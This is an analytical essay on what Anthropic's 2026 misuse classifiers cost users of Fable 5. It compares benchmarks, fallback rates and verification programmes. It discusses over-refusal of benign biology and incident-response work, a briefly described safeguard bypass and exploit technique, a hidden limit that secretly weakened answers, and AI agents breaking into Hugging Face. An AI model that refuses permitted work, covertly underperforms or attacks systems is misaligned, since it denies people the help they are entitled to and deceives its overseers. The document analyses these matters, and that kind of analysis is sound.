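When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it also released the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The fallback model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 later replaced it.

The launch announcement from Anthropic describes classifiers for three areas:

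- Cybersecurity: finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and other steps in an attack.
- Biology and chemistry: most requests, whether or not they look harmful.
- Distillation: attempts to collect the model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

What happened to a flagged request depended on how the user reached the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model, explains that the chat apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and told the user. Developers using the company's programming interface (API) got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

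The launch therefore supplied most of the runs needed to measure the filter's capability cost. Mythos 5, tested with its safeguards off, shows how the model performs unfiltered, and Fable 5 shows how it performs with the real filter. Opus 4.8 shows roughly what users are left with when the filter flags everything. There was no run of Fable 5 with a perfect detector, so the difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 combines the capability lost to the filter's rules with the capability lost to detection mistakes.

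### What the matched scores show

Anthropic published scores for all three models on four tests. The two SWE-bench tests use problems from real software projects, and OSWorld-Verified measures how well a model operates a computer. The last column gives the share of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 that Fable 5 kept.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 93% |
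| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 97% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 30% |

The filter lowered scores by at most half a point on the first three tests, too little to distinguish from noise. On Terminal-Bench it lowered the score by 3.7 points, because a classifier interrupted 20.9% of the attempts and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the work on those attempts.

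That loss is larger than the fallback rate would suggest. If the interrupted attempts had been typical, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it usually does, Fable 5 would have lost 20.9% of its 5.3-point lead, or 1.1 points. The actual loss is equivalent to a drop of about 18 points in the success rate on interrupted attempts. The classifiers may have tended to interrupt tasks on which Fable 5's lead is greatest. Opus 4.8 may also have struggled to finish work that another model had begun. Chance could explain some of the gap, since each score comes from five attempts at each of 89 tasks and the difference between scores could easily be off by a couple of points.

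All four tests are mostly outside the subjects that the classifiers cover, but ProgramBench is well inside them. It gives a model a finished program without its source code and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of work. Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93%, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%, so a Fable 5 user would lose about five points. This loss is rule cost because the classifiers are meant to cover dual-use work as well as attacks, even though nobody in the test is attacking anything.

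For biology, the only available comparison is between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. On the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40.0%. If every question fell back to Opus 4.8, the filter would lower the score by 6.1 points. The loss looks bigger in open-ended research. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. A biologist who wanted help thinking of experiments probably lost more than the test scores imply.

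### Why the fallback rates differ so much

Published fallback rates for the launch version range from 2% to 100%.

| Where | Counted in | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, a test of professional work | Tasks | 2% |
| Ordinary use | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | Tasks | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Attempts | 20.9% |
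| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks | About 35% |
| ProgramBench | Tasks | 100% |

Most of the variation comes from the subject matter. Artificial Analysis, which ran three of these tests, recorded the lowest rate on office work, where science questions are rare. Agents' Last Exam consists of long jobs that an AI agent must do alone. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam*, they come from 55 branches of industry. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the newsletter The Batch, reports that the classifiers flagged the exam's science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Because the jobs are long, the classifiers also have more chances to flag something.

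None of these rates applies to every user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. If such questions make up a few percent of sessions, we should expect an average below 5% even when biologists hardly ever get an answer from the stronger model.

Fallback also costs users money because they still pay for rerouted requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Running Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5 cost about $2,174, compared with at most $1,974 for earlier Opus models. But Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, so the filter may account for little of the difference.

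### Refusals scored in two ways

Vals AI tested Fable 5 through the API and got so many refusals that it set up Opus 4.8 as a fallback. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the refusals mainly affected four tests, including Terminal-Bench and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions. Vals AI also published a second set of scores, in which it counted every refusal as a failure.

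| Test | Fallback answers count | Refusals count as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |

On a test with right and wrong answers, the difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. On GPQA Diamond, that share was 37.6%, so the classifiers blocked at least that many questions. They blocked at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly by itself. Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th on the GPQA ranking, but its overall index barely changed because so little of the index covers the blocked subjects.

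The unfiltered model, Mythos 5, scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond in Anthropic's own test. The filters therefore lowered the score by about 39 points with refusals and about 0.9 points with fallback. With only 198 questions, 0.9 points is within the noise, and the two companies may have run the test differently. Both figures are useful because they describe different users. The chat apps behaved like the scoring with refusals, and the API behaved like the scoring with fallback unless the developer had changed the default setting.

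The 0.9 points would be a poor guide to harder work. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them, so replacing one with another makes little difference. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 49.8%. If the flagged questions are typical of that exam, diverting one to Opus 4.8 lowers the chance of a right answer by about nine percentage points. At a 9% fallback rate, the whole score would fall by about 0.8 points.

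### The diverted tasks in Agents' Last Exam

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where a classifier brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% across both groups.

The filter's effect on the diverted tasks is the difference between their 17.6% pass rate and the rate Fable 5 would have achieved on them without the filter. The 5.2-point difference between the first two figures doesn't measure this, because the classifiers diverted tasks by subject and the untouched tasks only show how well Fable 5 does on other work. If Fable 5 would have passed 30% of the diverted tasks, the filter lowered the pass rate on them by 12.4 points; if it would have passed 17.6% anyway, the filter had no effect on the rate. Running Mythos 5 on the same tasks would provide the missing figure, but outside evaluators had no access to it.

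Other models' results allow a rough estimate of how much diversion lowered Fable 5's score. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model at the time, passed 23.8% of what appear to be the same untouched tasks and 24.0% of the whole exam. It must therefore have passed about 24% or 25% of the diverted tasks, which suggests they weren't unusually hard. Fable 5 was one point behind GPT-5.5 on untouched tasks and about seven points behind on diverted ones, so diversion may have lowered its pass rate on those tasks by about six points. A comparison with Opus 4.8 gives a similar estimate. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the untouched tasks, seven points fewer than Fable 5. If Fable 5's lead were the same on the diverted tasks, losing it would lower the pass rate there by seven points.

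I would not put much weight on either estimate, and the published figures are hard to reconcile. If classifiers diverted 35% of the tasks, the combined pass rate should be 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently. If the pass rate on diverted tasks fell by six or seven points, the overall score fell by between 1 and 2.5 points, depending on which share is right. The number of tasks may also be small. A later version of the exam has 122 reference tasks. If the June version was about that size and 35% were diverted, chance alone could easily move the pass rate on the diverted tasks by six points.

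### What the launch figures leave out

Anthropic's fallback rate of under 5% counts every session in which a classifier intervened, including any in which someone really was trying to plan an attack, so it is not a false positive rate. The company did not publish the share of flags that were mistakes. That share can't be calculated from test results either, because whether a flag on a harmless exam question is a mistake depends on whether the classifier was meant to divert only harmful requests or most requests about biology and chemistry.

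The figures also omit people who gave up. Suppose classifiers interrupt 40 of every 1,000 sessions, and the users in half of those sessions go back to an older model or switch to a competitor. The interruption rate falls from 4% to about 2% (20 of 980), although the filter is just as strict and the users who left have lost more than before. The launch data cover too short a time to show much of this effect, because the launch version was in use for only a few days. The US government issued an export control directive on June 12, after learning of a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access.

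As that report also shows, useful scores don't measure missed harm. Before the launch, Anthropic found that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to get around the classifiers. Outsiders in a separate bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. None of these tests measured how often the classifiers miss harmful requests in real traffic, so we can't tell whether a looser filter would have let through much more harm.

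Anthropic's data retention rule for Fable 5, a safety measure, directly reduced the evidence available. It required all users to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to find attacks and false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to share its secret questions with Anthropic.

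### The complaints, and Anthropic's case for caution

Many of the complaints were about biology. Silicon Canals, a news site, described tests by journalists at The Verge and Business Insider in which Fable 5 passed the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier triggered at the start of nearly every new session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even when the only message was "Hello." The classifier may have been reacting to other text that the tool sent with the greeting, but the researcher still lost access to the stronger model.

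Unlike the averages, these anecdotes show that some errors were glaring, but they can't be used to estimate how common such errors were, because people post about a blocked greeting and not about a session that went well.

AI researchers also objected to a fourth safeguard, aimed at people building frontier language models. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the model at first still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective without telling the user. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and some safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic objected too.

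A hidden limit makes the tax especially hard to measure. Testers can count refusals and fallbacks, but when a filter secretly weakens an answer, they can't tell its effect from an ordinary mistake by the model. A user may also spend days on bad advice without knowing that another model would have done better. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether.

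The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson later acknowledged that the safeguards had been too stringent. The company argued that a broad filter let it release the model sooner, and that the danger in biology was serious enough to justify it.

Anthropic had some evidence for the danger. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 on a plan to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the six teams included an expert in plant disease, and two of the other three teams beat all of them. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, and Anthropic concluded that the model still could not replace most world-class experts. But if Mythos 5 can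 stand in for scarce expertise in defending a crop, it may do the same for someone who wants to attack one. The result also suggests how much an honest biologist could gain from the unfiltered model, but no team used Opus 4.8, so the exercise doesn't measure how much biologists lost by falling back to it.

How much capability users lost depends on the alternative used for comparison. Before June 9, Opus 4.8 was the best Claude model available to the public. After that date, biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 were about as well off on those questions as before, while programmers and office workers gained a better model. If Anthropic would otherwise have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise filter, launching with the broad one made most users better off and few much worse off. This is a good argument for launching with a crude filter and a fallback. It is weaker for developers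 whose software met outright refusals, and it doesn't justify the hidden safeguard at all. It also justifies the excess blocking only until a more precise classifier is ready.

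## What developers recovered after launch

On August 7, 2026, two months after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier that had blocked almost everything. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of rules about what to flag, to describe harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would let them through. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. The team then updated the training data to match and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

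Most of the people who gained were asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, though healthcare professionals also got more help with clinical tasks. Their questions had fallen within Anthropic's safety margin of probably harmless requests. The classifier had the same information before and after the update, so the help these users regained had been part of the detector cost, provided misses didn't rise.

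Professional biologists gained much less, because Anthropic still diverted dual-use requests. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. That loss comes from the rule on dual-use requests, so further retraining can't recover it.

### Why 85% fewer fallbacks is not 85% of the gap

Anthropic did not publish a miss rate with the update. It wrote only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. A developer can always reduce fallbacks by raising the threshold, so without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

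Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks and the update removed 850 of them. The share of the gap recovered depends on how many of the 1,000 requests the rule forbade. If it forbade 100, a perfect detector would have released the other 900, so the update closed 94% of the gap, as long as all 850 released requests were allowed. If the rule forbade 250, only 750 requests were allowed, so the update released at least 100 that the classifier should have caught, and part of the apparent improvement is a rise in missed harm.

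Counting fallbacks also treats them all as equal losses. Opus 5 can probably explain a cholesterol result nearly as well as Fable 5, but it may be much less help with designing a protein. If each of the 850 released requests had been losing 2% of an answer's value, and each of the remaining 150 loses 30%, the update would have removed 85% of the fallbacks but recovered only 27% of the lost value, or 17 of the 62 answers' worth.

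Anthropic has also used the 85% figure for two different quantities. In August it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, which include correctly blocked requests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave it as the fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be right if elementary questions made up nearly all of the launch fallbacks, but in that case a working biologist can learn very little from the figure.

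Some of the recovery may have come from a better fallback model instead of a better filter. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8, the original fallback, by 9.2 points, while Opus 5 scored 56.6%, 2.4 points behind Mythos 5. If biology questions follow the same pattern, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 recovered about three-quarters of the loss on each diverted question. A stronger fallback also gives more help to people whose harmful requests the classifier correctly diverts, although Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5.

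### Broader cybersecurity filters in July, narrower ones in September

The cybersecurity filter at first became more disruptive for honest users. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic brought the model back on July 1, it added a classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier "comes at the cost of flagging benign requests more often" in routine coding and debugging.

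The broader filter added little direct protection, if Anthropic's own tests are right. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. So attackers could get the same results elsewhere after Anthropic blocked the technique in Fable 5. But Anthropic trained the classifier while working with the government to restore access, and users lose less from a broader filter than from having no model at all.

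Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, reports in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the re-released model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about 10 points below its June score. Opus 4.8, which handled the blocked prompts, scored 45.3%. Fable 5's lead therefore fell from about 19.5 points to 9.5, and programmers lost roughly half the benefit of the stronger model on this test. If the interrupted tasks were typical and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as it usually does, the classifiers would have had to interrupt about half of all tasks to cause this drop. More likely, the interruptions lowered the score by more than the switch to a weaker model would explain, as they appeared to do on Terminal-Bench at launch.

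Mercor found almost no change on professional-services tasks, which supports its view that the new classifier caused the drop. Running Mythos 5 on the same test would have given better evidence. The result also supports the warning in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that any score taken with the classifiers on describes "a moving target", because Anthropic can retune them at any time.

Fable 5.1 reversed some of this on September 1. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If "previous" means the July filter, the reduction was measured from a rate that had already risen since launch. Anthropic didn't publish the launch, July or September rates, but suppose the launch filter intervened 10 times per 1,000 sessions. If the July classifier doubled that to 20, a 60% cut would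 bring it down to 8, slightly better than at launch. If the July classifier tripled it to 30, the same cut would leave 12, slightly worse than at launch.

The 60% also combines two kinds of recovery. Part came from more precise classifiers, and part from a new rule that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. In June, Anthropic had listed finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers blocked on purpose. Blocking these requests was correct under the old rule, so allowing them recovers rule cost. Anthropic still described the whole change as 60% fewer false positives. It did not say how much each part contributed, so the 60% can't show how much its detection improved.

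The new rule still redirected penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), exploit generation and vulnerability scans of compiled programs. The looser filter also didn't necessarily bring back users who had left. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models. Perla's customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

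### When the filters blocked an investigation

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had driven the attack. To reconstruct what the agents had done, the security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first sent attack commands and exploit code from the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests.

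The July 16 disclosure did not name the providers. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that Hugging Face had since identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work."

Hugging Face instead ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems. The measurable loss was therefore limited to the time the team spent on blocked requests and any difference in quality between the models, neither of which the company estimated. A hospital or small business without the hardware to run a large model could have lost days in the middle of an attack.

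According to Hugging Face, the filters could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". A log of attack commands contains the same text whoever submits it, so no filter can do well from the text alone. The attacker "was bound by no usage policy". The company advised other defenders to have their own model ready before an incident, but added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

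### What it helps to know about the person asking

In a verification programme, the developer checks who a user is and what work they do, then applies looser safeguards to that user's requests. This gives the filter information that the text of a request can't provide.

How much capability verification recovers depends on who enrols. In an earlier example, 19,980 honest users and 100 malicious ones asked a dual-use question in identical words, and the filter was allowed to miss at most 50 of the malicious requests. With no other information, it had to refuse half of all users. The table shows the fewest honest users it would have to refuse if it also had each user's verification status.

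| Honest users verified | Malicious users verified | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9,990 |
| 5% | None | 9,490 |
| 60% | 2% | 4,078 |
| 60% | 50% | 7,992 |
| 60% | 60% | 9,990 |

A leaky check that most honest users enrol in can recover more of the loss than a perfect check that few enrol in. If half of malicious users can pass the check but most honest users enrol, it recovers a fifth of the loss. If no malicious user can pass but only 5% of honest users enrol, it recovers 5%.

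Anthropic's programme for security work, described in *Cyber Verification Program*, covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not the stronger Mythos when Hugging Face needed help in July. Since October 6, the programme has included Mythos and had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
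| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants for the Defense tier must prove their identity and describe their work, and individuals need a government photo ID. Red Team applicants must provide more evidence, such as security certifications, redacted test reports or public research. Organisations must also commit to security measures, including replacing access keys at least every seven days, because an attacker who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards.

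The application review is itself a filter that can turn away honest people. A small testing firm that lacks certain industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers, so an honest new firm may not qualify. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access. A company that passes still needs separate approval to use the models on its customers' behalf, and it can't yet offer a product that lets those customers prompt the model directly.

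Approval also takes time. According to an October version of the page, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. By December it aimed to answer Defense tier applications within two days, but high demand was pushing Red Team reviews past their two-week target. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. Even a two-day wait is long during an attack, so a security team would need to enrol in advance. Approved users may still face some wrongful blocks, and the programme leaves the biology safeguards unchanged.

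Verified users also give up some privacy, because the programme requires them to let Anthropic retain their data. For Mythos, the default is 30 days, after which Anthropic deletes the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A log that reviewers can't alter records each time someone views the data. Organisations already exempt from retention can keep that exemption for internal work, and Anthropic is developing a way to store the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. A company that can't accept any of these terms doesn't recover the lost capability.

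Biologists waited longer than security teams for access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, had enrolled only its first participants when Fable 5.1 came out in September, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described it then as invite-only. By mid-November researchers could apply. The programme gives approved researchers Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, so it covers much of the work that the August update left blocked.

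Few figures are available on how many users have recovered access through verification. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the number of organisations with access to Mythos at about 200 in early June, but Anthropic had selected those organisations before it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's programme pages don't give the number of applications, approvals or rejections. The high demand for Red Team reviews suggests that many professionals want the looser safeguards, but some are still waiting because of a backlog.

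OpenAI has similar programmes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their governance, biosafety and security before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". A biologist without such an institution can't use this route. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber for security work. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in it and calls Anthropic's programme similar. Neither comparison includes rejection rates for honest applicants, so neither shows which company wrongly excludes fewer people.

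A developer can also recover some capability without verifying users, by limiting what they can do with the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. The customer gets the stronger model's help with that task but can't ask it for an exploit.

### Fable 5.2 and the pause on new models

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, again as the restricted version of a Mythos model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the restricted model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong, and directs organisations that need the blocked capabilities to the verification programmes.

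The remaining capability loss on general work is small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for both versions on only one test, Terminal-Bench-Science, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 74.6%. Anthropic had earlier estimated this test's standard error at about four points per model, so the difference could easily be noise.

Anthropic published scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2 on subjects that the safeguards cover. The best available stand-in for a fallback is Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 scored 8.7 points higher than Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, 8.3 points higher on rediscovering known vulnerabilities, and 2.5 points higher on designing proteins that bind to a target. An unverified user may lose more, because the public version of Opus 5.5 has its own safeguards. Six months of changes had reduced the capability loss for most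 people, but security professionals and biologists still had to apply to regain the capabilities they had lost.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Fable 5.2 stayed on sale. The pause is separate from the delay in training the company's next model, which Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

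Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Fable 5, which it released with a crude biology filter rather than wait for a better one. The launch filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, whereas a pause denies users the model in every session. If the new model would help equally in all of them, a pause forgoes at least 20 times as much benefit per week as a launch with filters like those of June. A pause would therefore be a poor choice if false positives were the only problem, since a broad filter could again protect the public while engineers refined it. It makes more sense if Anthropic believes that its filters would miss too much misuse of a more capable model, and that stricter filters would not solve the problem.

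Weak detection caused this delay, although the tax itself doesn't include delays. With a perfect detector, Anthropic would have no reason to hold a model back because of its misuse filters. Better filters can end the delay, but users will still have lost weeks of access to the new model.

Some critics of the essay wanted much more delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause was meant to allow time to learn how to align superintelligent AI, and better misuse filters would not shorten the time needed.
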